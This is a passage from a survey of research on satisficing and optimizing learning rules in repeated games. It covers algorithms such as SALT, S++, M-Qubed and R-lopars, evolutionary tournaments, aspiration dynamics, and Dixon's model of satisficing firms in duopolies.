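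Crandall measures success by "disappointment", the difference between what the agent earned and what its best single strategy would have earned if used throughout. Unlike regret, it accounts for how the other player would have responded to that strategy. For example, over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, constant cooperation earns 3 per round and constant defection earns 1.2. A constant defector has no regret, because defecting was the better reply to each move tit-for-tat made. Its disappointment is 1.8 per round, because constant cooperation would have earned that much more.

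Satisficing over strategies typically produced less disappointment in the first 1,000 rounds than three other ways of choosing among the same strategies. Crandall then added a filter that admits only strategies that could earn at least the agent's current aspiration if all went well. A version called S++, which researchers later paired with people, therefore tries the most promising strategies first and moves to more modest ones as its aspiration falls. It also has a loss limit like M-Qubed's, and it switches to its estimated best reply when that reply has the best record. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its average disappointment over twelve opponents and ten games was below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds.

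In a further test, eight algorithms played 50 random games with three actions per player. Over the first 1,000 rounds, S++ and another algorithm with the same filter earned the most. Late in the 50,000-round matches, they did as well as M-Qubed. S++ needs to know both players' payoffs, but errors about the other player's payoffs hardly affected its performance.

### Whether these rules still satisfice

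SALT behaves like a satisficer between trembles, unless it has fallen back on its maximin action. But it sets its aspiration by comparing what different aspirations have earned, and over time it picks the highest-earning one more often, so in effect it optimizes its aspiration. Simon's house seller also adjusts his threshold, but he does not work out which threshold would earn the most over many sales.

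This search still differs from an ordinary learning optimizer's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a Q-learner without memory compares two actions and usually learns that defecting earns more. SALT compares whole stretches of play, including the partner's reactions. With another satisficer, a long stretch that begins with an aspiration near 3 can average close to 3, while one of constant defection averages little more than 1. SALT can therefore learn to set an aspiration that only cooperation can meet.

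M-Qubed is harder to classify, but it fits the definition of a learning optimizer better than that of a satisficer, although Crandall and Goodrich called it a more complicated version of the S-algorithm in 2008. It has no aspiration level and, apart from some exploration, it takes the action with the highest estimate unless it is protecting itself. Like satisficers, it starts with expectations that are too high and searches until they have come down. S++ is a mixture of the two, since it uses an aspiration to choose among strategies but follows its estimated best reply once that has proved as good as the others.

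### Slow or fast aspirations

None of these designs settles how fast aspirations should move. The earlier results pull in opposite directions.

| Other player | Better persistence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another satisficer | High | Both must find cooperation before their aspirations fall too far |
| Opponent that pumps | High | The average payoff stays closer to the maximin value |
| Constant defector | Low | Learning to defect costs about 80 points at 0.99 and 8 at 0.9 |
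| Myopic best responder in Roy's game | Low | A single high payoff must make the poor equilibrium unacceptable |

In Crandall and Goodrich's tests, SALT used values between 0.95 and 0.99, which made it adjust too slowly for either of Roy's examples. No single value is safe, because a satisficer does not know in advance which kind of player it will meet.

SALT's trembles partly solve this problem because they can raise the aspiration in one jump, while it otherwise moves slowly. In Roy's second example, where both players earn 10 if they choose H, suppose a SALT agent and a myopic best responder are stuck in the poor equilibrium. When SALT trembles to an aspiration above 1, it starts choosing at random and plays H half the time. The best responder needs only a 1 in 8 chance of meeting H to play it too, so the pair would soon reach the good equilibrium. This fits Roy's finding that the speed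 of adjustment does not matter when only the satisficer's aspiration is subject to errors. Trembles do not help against a constant defector, which profits from high aspirations.

Tournament results suggest that learning speed matters little in very long matches. Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich, in *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information*, tested a fast and a slow version of each of eleven algorithms and found no overall advantage for either. Crandall and Goodrich found no significant relation between how quickly learning algorithms settled down and how much they earned in random games with conflicting or opposed interests, but in common-interest games the faster algorithms earned more (a correlation of −0.71 between settling time and payoff). Matches in both studies lasted 300,000 rounds, so a loss of 80 points to a constant defector came to less than 0.0003 per round, compared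 with 0.4 per round in a 200-round match.

### The 2008 tournament

Crandall and Goodrich ran a tournament with five rules: SALT, the basic satisficing rule, and three learning optimizers (Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and Exp3). Each pair played 50 random games with five actions per player, for 200,000 rounds per game. The rules started with equal shares of a population, and those shares then changed according to replicator dynamics. SALT quickly took over, and none of the other rules could invade after that.

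Even a few SALT agents could invade a population of Q-learners, WoLF-PHC players or basic satisficers, because SALT earned more against each of these than they earned among themselves. Exp3 was harder to invade. SALT outscored Exp3 when the two met, but earned slightly less than Exp3 players earned against each other. It could therefore invade only if at least 10.16 percent of its matches were with other SALT agents, against whom it earned more.

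Crandall and Goodrich also ran the tournament separately for eight well-known games. Either SALT or the basic rule ended up with most of the population in seven of them. SALT won in games where starting aspirations cause trouble, such as the one with the safe action worth 88. In the prisoner's dilemma, the basic rule held 84 percent of the population after 1,000 generations and SALT held the remaining 16 percent, because SALT's continuing trembles lowered its payoffs slightly.

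When Crandall and Goodrich left SALT out, the basic rule took over completely in the random games and in the same seven games. Satisficers therefore did not need to search for the best aspiration to beat these three optimizers, although SALT did better than the basic rule when both took part. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, Q-learners took over whether or not SALT took part.

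### The 2011 tournaments

Crandall and colleagues raised the number of entrants to eleven. Two were satisficers, one with a persistence of 0.99 and one with 0.997. The second compared its aspiration with a running average of its payoffs instead of its last payoff. The other nine were learning optimizers, including four versions of Q-learning and a new algorithm called R-lopars. Each pair played twelve well-known games for 300,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every match 50 times.

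R-lopars adapts M-Qubed for when an agent sees only its own payoffs. It records its last action and payoff, which in many games reveal what the other player did. For each combination of last action and payoff, it estimates the long-run value of every action, starting from the highest value that seems possible. It has no maximin strategy to fall back on.

In the same year, Crandall and Goodrich published the results of a tournament with 17 entrants, including M-Qubed and one satisficer with a persistence of 0.99. In this tournament the agents could see each other's actions. The table shows the satisficers' share of the population after 1,000 generations in all three tournaments, counting SALT as a satisficer. It also lists the leading rule where satisficers ended up with less than half.

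| Game | 5 entrants | 11 entrants | 17 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 0%, R-lopars | 99% |
| Stag hunt | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Chicken | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Tricky game | 100% | 40%, R-lopars | 52% |
| Security game | 100% | 0%, R-lopars | 0%, M-Qubed |
| Shapley's game | 100% | 0%, R-lopars | 0%, M-Qubed |
| Battle of the sexes | 0%, Q-learning | 0%, GIGA-WoLF | 0%, Hyper-Q |
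| Common-interest game | not played | 100% | at most 17%, fictitious play |
| Coordination with rival preferences | not played | 0%, Q-learning | 0%, fictitious play |
| Offset game | not played | 0%, GIGA-WoLF | 0%, fictitious play |

Satisficers did best in games where both players gain from an outcome that looks risky or unattractive to a short-sighted optimizer. Roy's game, a stag hunt, is one example, and many optimizers learn to play the safer action in it. In chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the other yields, but if neither yields, both get the worst payoff. Satisficers playing each other learn to yield together, which gives each 0.84 out of a possible 1.

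Satisficers did badly in games that reward stubbornness. In the 2011 version of the battle of the sexes, one player gets 1 and the other 0.67 when they coordinate. The rules that did well kept playing the action that could earn them the most. A satisficer whose aspiration has fallen to 0.67 accepts the smaller payoff instead of holding out for 1.

Satisficers also failed in games that require taking turns. In the offset game only one player can score in any round, and in Shapley's game, a relative of rock, paper, scissors, at most one can. A basic satisficer repeats a single action when satisfied, so it cannot learn to alternate. Satisficers still took over Shapley's game in 2008. Crandall and Goodrich found that two basic satisficers averaged about 33 out of 100 there, compared with 50 for two Q-learners or two Exp3 players. The satisficers must therefore have made up for this when they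 played the optimizers.

The table leaves out two zero-sum games, matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. With eleven entrants, the population never settled in either game, and optimizers made up most of it on average. In matching pennies, however, the slower satisficer had the highest average score, 0.587, compared with 0.5 for an even contest.

In random games with eleven entrants, R-lopars had the highest average payoff whether the players' interests were shared, mixed or opposed. When interests were mixed, it averaged 0.847, against 0.79 for each satisficer. When they were opposed, the two satisficers came ninth and eleventh.

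### Why a top scorer can die out

In the prisoner's dilemma with eleven entrants, the slower satisficer had the highest average score, 0.361. R-lopars scored 0.360 and the other satisficer 0.358, but R-lopars eventually made up the whole population. The payoffs were the standard ones divided by five, so all three scores equal about 1.8 per round on the usual scale.

An average score gives every partner equal weight, including rules that soon die out. In an evolving population, the weight shifts towards successful rules until only results among them matter. The following payoffs are invented to illustrate this. A tournament has ten entrants, eight of them weak.

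| | Against each weak rule | Against the satisficer | Against the optimizer | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisficer** | 1.60 | 2.80 | 2.60 | 1.82 |
| **Optimizer** | 1.50 | 2.85 | 2.90 | 1.78 |

The satisficer has the higher average because it does better against the eight weak rules. Once those rules are gone, the optimizer earns more against either remaining partner, so it takes over whatever the proportions of the two. Something similar must have happened with R-lopars, since the satisficers lost their whole share even though they started level with it. The published scores are averages over partners or games, so they don't show which pairing decided the outcome.

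With 17 entrants, the reversal favored the satisficer. M-Qubed had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.301, and the satisficer came third with 0.294, but the satisficer ended up with 98.6 percent of the population and M-Qubed with the rest. Because M-Qubed and R-lopars are closely related, these results do not show that optimizers with high initial expectations generally beat or lose to satisficers in this game. The two tournaments also differed in their other entrants and in what the agents could observe.

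High initial expectations seem to matter more than the choice between satisficing and optimizing. When Crandall and Goodrich started M-Qubed's estimates at random values instead of high ones, its average share of the population fell to nearly zero in random games with shared or mixed interests. Crandall and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning that differed only in their initial estimates, and the one that started high earned more on average. Satisficers and optimizers that start with high expectations both reject mediocre outcomes early on, which gives them time to find better ones. The optimizers have the added advantage of being able to learn a good reply to partners that will not cooperate.

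### How the entrants shape the result

The 2008 tournament had no optimizer that combined high initial expectations with a memory of the last round. Satisficers took over the security game and Shapley's game that year, but they disappeared from both in 2011 when R-lopars or M-Qubed took part. The 2008 results alone would have seemed like good evidence that satisficers beat optimizers in these games, but they did not hold once better optimizers entered.

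Weak entrants can also make a rule look stronger than it is. Crandall and Goodrich ran 16 of their 17 algorithms in random zero-sum games, where M-Qubed led at first because it could exploit insecure rules. As these died out, it played more of its matches against regret minimizers and lost a little in each one. M-Qubed would have won a tournament that stopped early, but its share began to fall after about 100 generations and was close to zero after 1,000.

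No entrant in these evolutionary tournaments knew the satisficers' rule or tried to pump their aspirations, so the tournaments tested satisficers against learning optimizers but not modelling optimizers. In a zero-sum game, an entrant designed to pump aspirations could profit from basic satisficers while they remained common, much as M-Qubed profited from the insecure rules. It would gain less from SALT, which would learn to fall back on its maximin action.

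## Which rule spreads when a population can switch between them

In the tournament populations, partners stayed together for up to 300,000 rounds, and information cost nothing. In Dziubiński and Roy's model, agents meet a new partner each time, and an optimizer has to pay for the information it needs. Agents can also switch rules when they see that users of the other rule earn more. Satisficers can drive out optimizers in this model, but only because optimizing has a cost. In other models, they can do so even when optimizing costs nothing, provided that partners stay together.

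### A free rule and a costly one

The agents play the coordination game, in which matching on H gives a higher payoff than matching on L. The optimizers are myopic best responders. To find their best action, they must learn how many satisficers there are and how many of those play H, which reduces their payoff slightly in every period. Dziubiński and Roy assume that when the optimizers' best action depends on what other optimizers do, they all choose the action that gives them the higher payoff as a group. The satisficers have no such reduction in payoff. They share one fixed aspiration level, and they are more likely to switch actions the further their payoff falls below it.

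Everyone can see the average payoff of each group. When one group earns less, some of its members adopt the other rule. New satisficers start with H at the same rate that existing satisficers play it.

Suppose H pays 2, L pays 1 and the information costs 0.1. Half the population are satisficers, and half of these play H. The optimizers' best action is H, so three quarters of all partners play H. An optimizer earns 2 in three quarters of its matches, which averages 1.5, or 1.4 after the cost. A satisficer that plays H also averages 1.5, but one that plays L earns 1 in only a quarter of its matches, which averages 0.25. The satisficers therefore average 0.875, and some of them become optimizers.

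### High aspirations

The remaining satisficers keep learning. Suppose their aspiration level is above 1. A satisficer that plays L gets 0 against an optimizer and 1 against another agent playing L. Both payoffs are too low, so it may switch to H after either match. A satisficer that plays H is disappointed only when it meets a satisficer playing L, and for each one that leaves H after such a match, another leaves L. The other matches move satisficers only from L to H, so the share playing H keeps rising.

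Once about 95 percent of the satisficers play H, satisficers earn more than optimizers, and agents start switching back to satisficing. When all satisficers play H, they earn 2 and optimizers earn 1.9. The optimizers die out, and the remaining agents all play the efficient action, H.

Dziubiński and Roy prove that with these payoffs the population always ends up there if more than a third of the satisficers play H at the start. The initial number of optimizers doesn't matter as long as there are some satisficers, and the cost can be arbitrarily small as long as it is positive. But the model assumes an infinitely large population, in which satisficers can become very rare without disappearing. In a small population, the last satisficer might become an optimizer before learning to play H.

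The population can also settle in a state where both rules survive. This requires the optimizers to play L, which they do only if satisficers make up more than half of the population and fewer than a third of the satisficers play H. The aspiration level must also be only slightly above the payoff for L, and the cost must be in a suitable range.

One of Dziubiński and Roy's simulations has payoffs of 5 and 2, an aspiration level of 2.15 and an information cost of 0.1. Solving their equations for this case gives a stable mix of about 93 percent satisficers and 7 percent optimizers. Only about 6 percent of the satisficers play H at any moment. A satisficer that gets 2 from L is slightly dissatisfied and occasionally tries H, but it nearly always gets 0 and soon returns to L. On average, these failed attempts reduce the satisficers' payoff by as much as the information cost reduces the optimizers',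 so neither group has a reason to change its rule. Both groups average about 1.78, though everyone could earn 5 if they all played H. When Dziubiński and Roy raised the aspiration level to 2.7 and the information cost to 1, this low-payoff mix disappeared and the optimizers died out.

### Low aspirations

If the aspiration level is no higher than the payoff for L, satisficers accept either equilibrium and switch only after a mismatch. Mismatches between two satisficers cancel out, so the group moves towards whatever the optimizers are playing. Acquiring information keeps reducing the optimizers' payoffs, and they eventually die out. The share of satisficers playing H then stops changing.

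What the satisficers end up playing depends on where they started. With payoffs of 2 and 1 and a cost of 0.1, at least 94 percent of them will play H in the end if more than 39 percent did so at first. If the optimizers start out playing L, the population may end up with almost everyone playing L and earning 1. Low aspirations thus help satisficers displace optimizers without ensuring that they do well afterwards. (Dziubiński and Roy could not rule out endless cycles in which the optimizers keep changing their action.)

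### Without the cost

The result depends on the 0.1 cost of information. Without it, both groups would earn 2 when everyone plays H, and the satisficers would not displace the optimizers. Dziubiński and Roy point out that optimizers would then never average less than satisficers, since both groups face the same mix of partners. The same is true in games with a dominant action, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where optimizing is free, so they limit their conclusions to games where the best action depends on what others do.

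The 0.1 deduction also has to continue after there is nothing left to learn. An optimizer could avoid it by repeating H without checking whether H is still the best action, but then it would be behaving like a satisficer.

Optimizers have better prospects in a later version of the model. In the 2007 version, agents leave the worse-paid rule at a rate that depends only on the difference in payoffs, so a rule can spread quickly even if almost nobody uses it. Optimizers never took over completely in that version. Dziubiński and Roy (2012), in *Popularity of reinforcement-based and belief-based learning models*, instead used replicator dynamics, under which a rare rule spreads slowly. They found conditions under which only satisficers survive, only best responders survive, or both do, and the outcome can be efficient or inefficient.

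### Learning from actions not taken

Simple learners can outcompete more complex ones even when extra computation carries no penalty. *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) compares two learning rules that animals might inherit. Under both rules, a learner keeps a score for each action and tends to choose the action with the higher score. A trial-and-error learner updates only the score of the action it took. The other also updates the score of the action it did not take, using the payoff that action would have earned against the same move by its partner. A single parameter separates the two rules in the model, which builds on *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2014).

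The second rule is a learning optimizer. The trial-and-error rule resembles satisficing with an aspiration level fixed at zero, because an action becomes more likely after a positive payoff and less likely after a negative one. Dridi and Lehmann show that an impulsive version with a one-round memory behaves like Pavlov.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −3. After a round of mutual cooperation, a trial-and-error learner credits cooperation with 2. The optimizer does too, but it also credits defection with 5, the payoff it would have received by defecting. If the partner defects, the optimizer credits defection with 0 and cooperation with −3. Defection therefore gains 3 points on cooperation in every round, so the optimizer always learns to defect.

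A trial-and-error learner paired with this optimizer soon finds that cooperating costs it 3, so it learns to defect too. But two trial-and-error learners can end up cooperating if both are inclined to cooperate at the start. Once learning is over, each type earns the following:

| Match | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Two trial-and-error learners that began by favouring cooperation | 2 |
| Trial-and-error learner with optimizer | 0 |
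| Two optimizers | 0 |

Trial-and-error learners do better than optimizers at every mix of the two rules, because they earn 2 with each other and lose nothing to the optimizers. They take over even though the optimizers have more information and give up no payoff to get it. The extra information misleads the optimizers because it rests on the assumption that the partner would have made the same later moves whatever the optimizer did.

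This calculation ignores what players earn while they are still learning. In simulations with 500 rounds per lifetime, this made little difference. But when Dridi and Lehmann shortened lifetimes and made learners less sensitive to payoffs, trial-and-error learning was no longer evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma. The trial-and-error learners took too long to stop cooperating with optimizers, as did the satisficer that loses 80 points before it learns to defect.

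### Fixed partners and changing partners

Dridi and Lehmann also ran simulations in which everyone met a new partner each round. The table shows the share of trial-and-error learners at the end of evolution. In each cell, the first figure is for learners that eventually settle on one action and the second for learners that keep exploring.

| Game | Initial tendencies | Fixed partners | New partner each round |
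|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | All favour cooperation | 99%, 98% | 20%, 5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | All favour defection | 98%, 50% | 48%, 4% |
| Hawk–dove | Trial-and-error learners favour Hawk, optimizers Dove | 97%, 98% | 18%, 11% |
| Hawk–dove | Trial-and-error learners favour Dove, optimizers Hawk | 1%, 1% | 7%, 5% |
| Coordination | All favour the same action | 27%, 56% | 1%, 6% |

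With fixed partners, trial-and-error learners took over the prisoner's dilemma in three of the four cases. In one of these, they did so even though everyone initially favoured defection, because some pairs reached cooperation by chance. In the remaining case, trial-and-error learners kept exploring, so they still occasionally cooperated with optimizers, who exploited this. Whichever rule was common at the start then kept the other out, so the 50 percent for this case is an average of two opposite outcomes.

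Hawk–dove is a version of chicken. Two Doves share a prize, a Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Hawks fight and both lose. With fixed partners, whichever rule was initially more inclined to play Hawk won. Two trial-and-error learners can learn to share the prize, but this gives them no advantage, since a Hawk and a Dove together earn just as much. In the coordination game with fixed partners, both rules learn to coordinate, so trial and error would win if thinking reduced payoffs even slightly.

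With changing partners, the optimizers did at least as well in every game, and usually much better. In the prisoner's dilemma, trial-and-error learners that settle on one action cooperated only when they made up at least 80 percent of the population, and then the optimizers exploited them. The 48 percent in the table comes from a case where nearly everyone defected, so both rules earned about the same. In hawk–dove, the trial-and-error learners played Dove too often. In the coordination game, they failed to agree on one action across the whole population, while the optimizers did agree on one.

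Satisficers won in Dziubiński and Roy's coordination game, even though partners changed there too. Optimizers in that model had to give up some payoff to get information, and one equilibrium was better than the other, so satisficers with high aspirations had a reason to leave the worse one. In Dridi and Lehmann's version, both equilibria gave the same payoff, and optimizers got information without losing any.

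Josephson's *A Numerical Analysis of the Evolutionary Stability of Learning Rules* is much less favourable to simple learners. He simulated a large population playing four different games and tested rules ranging from reinforcement learning, which uses only the payoffs an agent has received, to belief learning, which also uses the payoffs of untried actions. Only belief learning was evolutionarily stable in almost all cases, while reinforcement learning was unstable in almost all. However, Josephson's agents kept changing partners, and Dridi and Lehmann note that his findings agree with theirs for that kind of matching. Neither study gives a reason to expect simple learners to lose when partners stay together and can gain by cooperating.

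### Selection among aspiration levels

Dziubiński and Roy hold the aspiration level fixed, though it largely determines whether their population becomes efficient. In *Muddling Through* (1994), Binmore and Samuelson let aspiration levels compete and find that lower ones tend to displace higher ones.

In one model, agents from a large population play games with two equilibria. Occasionally, an agent adds a random shock to its recent average payoff and compares the total with its aspiration level. If the total is lower, the agent abandons its action and copies that of a randomly chosen member, sometimes incorrectly.

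Most of the time, nearly all agents play the same equilibrium, and the agents that spend the least time on the other action get the highest payoffs. An agent with high aspirations leaves a bad action quickly, but bad luck also makes it leave a good one. Suppose the better action yields 1, the worse one yields 0, and the random shocks to payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

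| Aspiration level | Chance of leaving the better action | Chance of leaving the worse action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 84% | 0.59 |
| −1 | 2.3% | 16% | 0.14 |

These are the chances at each review. Over a long time, the agent with the lower aspiration spends only about a quarter as much time on the worse action as the agent with the higher aspiration, because although it is slow to leave the worse action, it very rarely leaves the better one. An agent with a still lower aspiration would do even better, so selection keeps lowering aspirations.

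This reduces efficiency in some games. Binmore and Samuelson prove that with normal shocks and low enough aspirations, the population ends up in the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a two-action game, this is the equilibrium whose action earns more on average against a partner equally likely to choose either action. In Roy's stag hunt, H earns 4 against H and 0 against L, while L earns 3 against H and 1 against L. Both average 2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. If L earned 2 against L instead of 1, it would average 2.5, and a population with very low aspirations would settle on L and earn 2 instead of 4.

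High aspirations could move a whole population to a better equilibrium, but everyone would benefit, including agents with low aspirations. Only the agents with high aspirations lose payoff by abandoning good actions too often. In a fixed partnership of two satisficers, by contrast, each player's aspiration has a large effect on what the pair does.

The downward pressure on aspirations depends on the kind of noise. Under the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme shocks much more often than the normal distribution, aspirations stop falling at some point because an agent with very low aspirations changes its action mostly after huge shocks, which are almost as likely to drive it from a good action as from a bad one. The efficient equilibrium may then survive. Binmore and Samuelson also compare aspiration levels only over very long periods. Speed could matter a great deal if circumstances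 keep changing, since an agent that aspires to −1 takes about six reviews to leave the worse action, while an agent that aspires to 1 takes about one.

### When agents experiment more after bad results

Dissatisfaction can also determine how often agents try a new rule. In Juang and Sabourian (2021), *Rules and Mutation*, agents choose from a large set of rules and may adopt any rule that has done best so far. They occasionally pick a rule at random, but less often when they are doing well. Partners change constantly, but a rule can respond to what happened in all recent matches, including those between other agents.

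Juang and Sabourian prove that if the set of rules is rich enough, the outcomes that survive in the long run give the worst-off player as much as possible. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual cooperation, because it gives the worse-off player 3, compared with 1 under mutual defection and 0 when one player exploits the other.

In a two-player game, a population needs at most three random changes to reach cooperation. Up to two of them introduce a rule that does well against current play and can therefore spread to everyone. One more then acts as a signal for all users of the rule to start cooperating. Similar rules could lead to any other outcome just as easily, so which outcome prevails depends on how often agents leave each one. They leave mutual cooperation least often because nobody does badly there.

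If agents experimented equally often after good and bad payoffs, any outcome could survive. The result also needs rules that keep cooperating even when defection would give a higher payoff in the current round. Juang and Sabourian show that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma cannot last if every rule must play a best response once everyone has been doing the same thing for a while. *Evolving Rules* (2025), a study of competing producers, notes that the theorem does not cover a standard model of such competition when firms can only imitate others or play a best response.

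### Satisficers among imitators

Many agents copy others who seem to be doing well, rather than satisficing or optimizing. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) compared a population of satisficers with a population of imitators, assuming that payoffs only weakly influence behaviour. The two populations always favour the same action in two-player games, but may favour different actions in games with more players. Which of the two rules spreads may therefore matter more to how larger groups behave than to how pairs do.

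The difference can be large when many players contribute to a common fund. In an example from *The Cooperation Ceiling*, cooperation under one standard model of imitation rises as contributions become more productive but never exceeds one half, and under another it stays well below that. The limit of one half does not apply to satisficers.

Satisficers can also bring back an action that has disappeared, because a dissatisfied satisficer may try it again. If everyone only imitates, an action is lost once its last user gives it up. *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules* (2019) put satisficers and imitators into one population playing the prisoner's dilemma and varied how often agents change their action at random. Earlier studies had found that random changes can easily undermine cooperation among agents that copy successful neighbours.

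In that model some agents imitate and others follow their aspirations. *When groups attract* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that individuals keep one way of learning for life. It cites an experiment in which people preferred whichever learning rule had predicted rewards more reliably. In its own model, cooperation evolves together with the choice between copying successful individuals and copying successful groups. The model does not include satisficers, so it does not show whether they would persist among agents that can change how they learn.

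### How often agents reconsider their rule

In most of these models, agents finish learning how to play before their rules are evaluated. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) found that which rule wins can depend on this assumption.

McAvoy and colleagues studied a learner much like the one that Press and Dyson's extortioner exploits. Its strategy depends on the last round, and it occasionally considers a small change, which it adopts only if its own payoff would rise. They call this selfish learning. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. When two selfish learners started with random strategies, only about 6 percent of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual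 defection.

A player using the rival rule usually accepts changes that raise the pair's combined payoff if the two players earn about the same. If their payoffs are far apart, the player mainly accepts changes that bring them closer together. When one player used this rule and the other was selfish, most pairs ended up cooperating.

When both players are defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the player with the rival rule tries some cooperation to raise the total. This lowers its payoff at first. But once it cooperates mainly in response to cooperation, its selfish partner earns more by cooperating too. Because the player with the rival rule also tries to keep payoffs equal, the partner can't take advantage of it for long.

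Under the invasion condition, a population of selfish learners is vulnerable because its members earn close to 0 with each other, while a newcomer with the rival rule earns close to 1 with a selfish partner. Unlike a satisficer among constant defectors, the newcomer can spread without meeting others of its kind.

The rival to selfish learning spreads only if agents revise their learning rules much less often than their strategies. McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish learning wins when both change at a similar pace. This is probably because an agent using the rival rule loses out early, when it starts to cooperate with a defector, and benefits only after its partner has adapted. If agents compare payoffs before then, the selfish rule looks better.

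Unlike a satisficer, the rival rule has no aspiration level and has to know both players' payoffs. It can also find outcomes that a basic satisficer cannot reach. In one game, both players do best by taking turns, which earns each 1.25 per round. Two selfish learners settled for repeating the same action and earning 1 in over 99 percent of runs, while a selfish learner paired with the rival rule learned to alternate in more than 99 percent. McAvoy and colleagues therefore show that a rule that maximizes its own payoff at each step can lose to another rule, but not that it would lose to satisficing.

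The timing problem also applies to satisficers. In the earlier example with a persistence of 0.99, satisficers resisted defectors only in partnerships of more than about 160 rounds. If agents compared the two rules after 100 rounds, they would have no reason to prefer satisficing, however long their partnerships lasted.

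## Market pressure and the advantage of not maximizing

A decision rule can spread through a market even if no firm compares it with other rules. Firms that earn too little go bankrupt, get taken over or lose their managers, while more profitable firms grow. The classic argument that this process leaves only profit maximizers works best for firms whose rivals do not react to them. When only a few firms compete, the same pressure can lead satisficers to cooperate, and a firm can earn more if its rivals know that it does not maximize profit.

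### The market selection argument

The economists Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) gave the classic argument that market competition selects for profit maximizers. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) summarizes the argument: firms that do not act as if they maximized profit lose out to more profitable rivals, so in the long run only firms that act like profit maximizers survive. On this argument, managers need not calculate anything or even know their firm's costs, because a firm that finds the best output by luck survives as well as one that worked it out. Mailath (1998) noted that economists commonly use this argument to justify assuming that agents optimize, and questioned whether it works.

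In Alchian's argument, a firm's profit results from its own choices. A wheat farm, for example, is too small to affect the price of wheat, so its best output does not depend on how any particular neighbour responds. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, points out that Alchian reasoned about a single small firm like this, or about a monopolist. In a duopoly, a market with two firms, each firm's profit depends on what both do. Market pressure then selects pairs of actions, and the surviving pair may include actions that neither firm would choose if it maximized its own profit.

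### Firms that must keep up with the average

Dixon's economy consists of a very large number of duopolies, and the same two firms always face each other. The firms are satisficers, and a dissatisfied firm has at least a small chance of trying any action. In the long run, a firm must aspire to at least the economy's average profit, because investors will not accept less. Dixon also assumes that no firm aspires to more than it would earn if both firms in its market maximized their joint profit.

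Suppose each market is a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping output low.

1. Two cooperating firms earn 3 each. No pair averages more than that, so the economy's average cannot exceed 3. Both firms are satisfied and keep cooperating.
2. Two defecting firms earn 1 each. This is below average as soon as any other pair does something else. Both firms then experiment, and at some point both try cooperation in the same round.
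3. If only one firm cooperates, it earns 0 and is dissatisfied. Sooner or later it defects too, and then both firms are dissatisfied.

Once a pair of firms starts cooperating, it therefore never stops. Dixon proves that the share of cooperating pairs approaches 100 percent in any game where two firms can maximize their joint profit while earning equal amounts, provided at least one pair cooperates at some point. Without that condition, every market could get stuck at the same low profit because no firm would be below average.

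Ordinary satisficers can learn to accept mutual defection if their aspirations fall too fast, but Dixon's firms cannot because the rest of the economy keeps their aspirations up.

### Why the pressure leads away from competition

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, so each produces 4 and earns 16. If both produce only 3, the price rises from 4 to 6 and each earns 18, which gives them the highest possible joint profit, 36.

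Dixon simulated this market in different units, with 21 possible outputs per firm. Early on, more pairs settled on the Nash equilibrium than on the joint maximum, because the Nash profit of 16 was still above average. Once the average rose past 16, these pairs became dissatisfied as well, and profits slowly converged to 18. Profits dropped sharply several times along the way, when the rising average made many pairs start searching at once. Convergence was slow because two firms choosing at random have only a 1 in 441 chance of both picking 3, the joint-maximum output.

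The outcome would be different if firms compared themselves only with rivals in their own market. Suppose one firm raises its output from 4 to 5 while the other stays at 4. The price falls to 3, and the larger firm earns 15, which is more than its rival's 12 but less than the 16 or 18 that firms elsewhere still earn. In a model by Fernando Vega-Redondo (1997), firms in a single market copy whichever firm earned the most, and this drives output up to the competitive level. Dixon's firms cannot settle at that level because both would earn less than the economy's average.

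The result also requires players to keep the same partner, because with random matching an exploited player's reaction would affect someone else. In Palomino and Vega-Redondo's model, players also aspire to something like the average payoff, but they change partners every round, and fewer than half of them end up cooperating.

### Limits of Dixon's result

As in Cho and Matsui's model, cooperation can fail when the payoff from exploiting a cooperator is too high. In one of Dixon's examples, a lone defector earns three times as much as a cooperating firm. Average earnings in the economy can then rise above what cooperating firms earn, so even cooperating firms become dissatisfied, and firms keep switching strategies indefinitely.

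Differences between firms cause a similar problem. If one firm in each market is less efficient than the other, it earns less than average even when every pair cooperates, so it starts to experiment. Dixon shows in an example that cooperation can still take over from many starting points if investors accept somewhat lower profits from inefficient firms.

Dixon's result also depends on how firms experiment. If a dissatisfied firm always switches to its best reply, it always defects, so no new pair ever starts to cooperate. Even a small chance of choosing the other action restores the result.

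None of this tests whether an optimizer could enter the economy. Suppose nearly all pairs cooperate and one firm defects in every round. Its partner's aspiration stays near 3, so the partner never settles on defection, just as a satisficer with a fixed aspiration of 2 never does. If the partner chooses at random, the defector earns as much on average as a cooperating firm. Market pressure helps satisficers cooperate with each other but stops them from protecting themselves against a defector.

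### How a bias can raise profits

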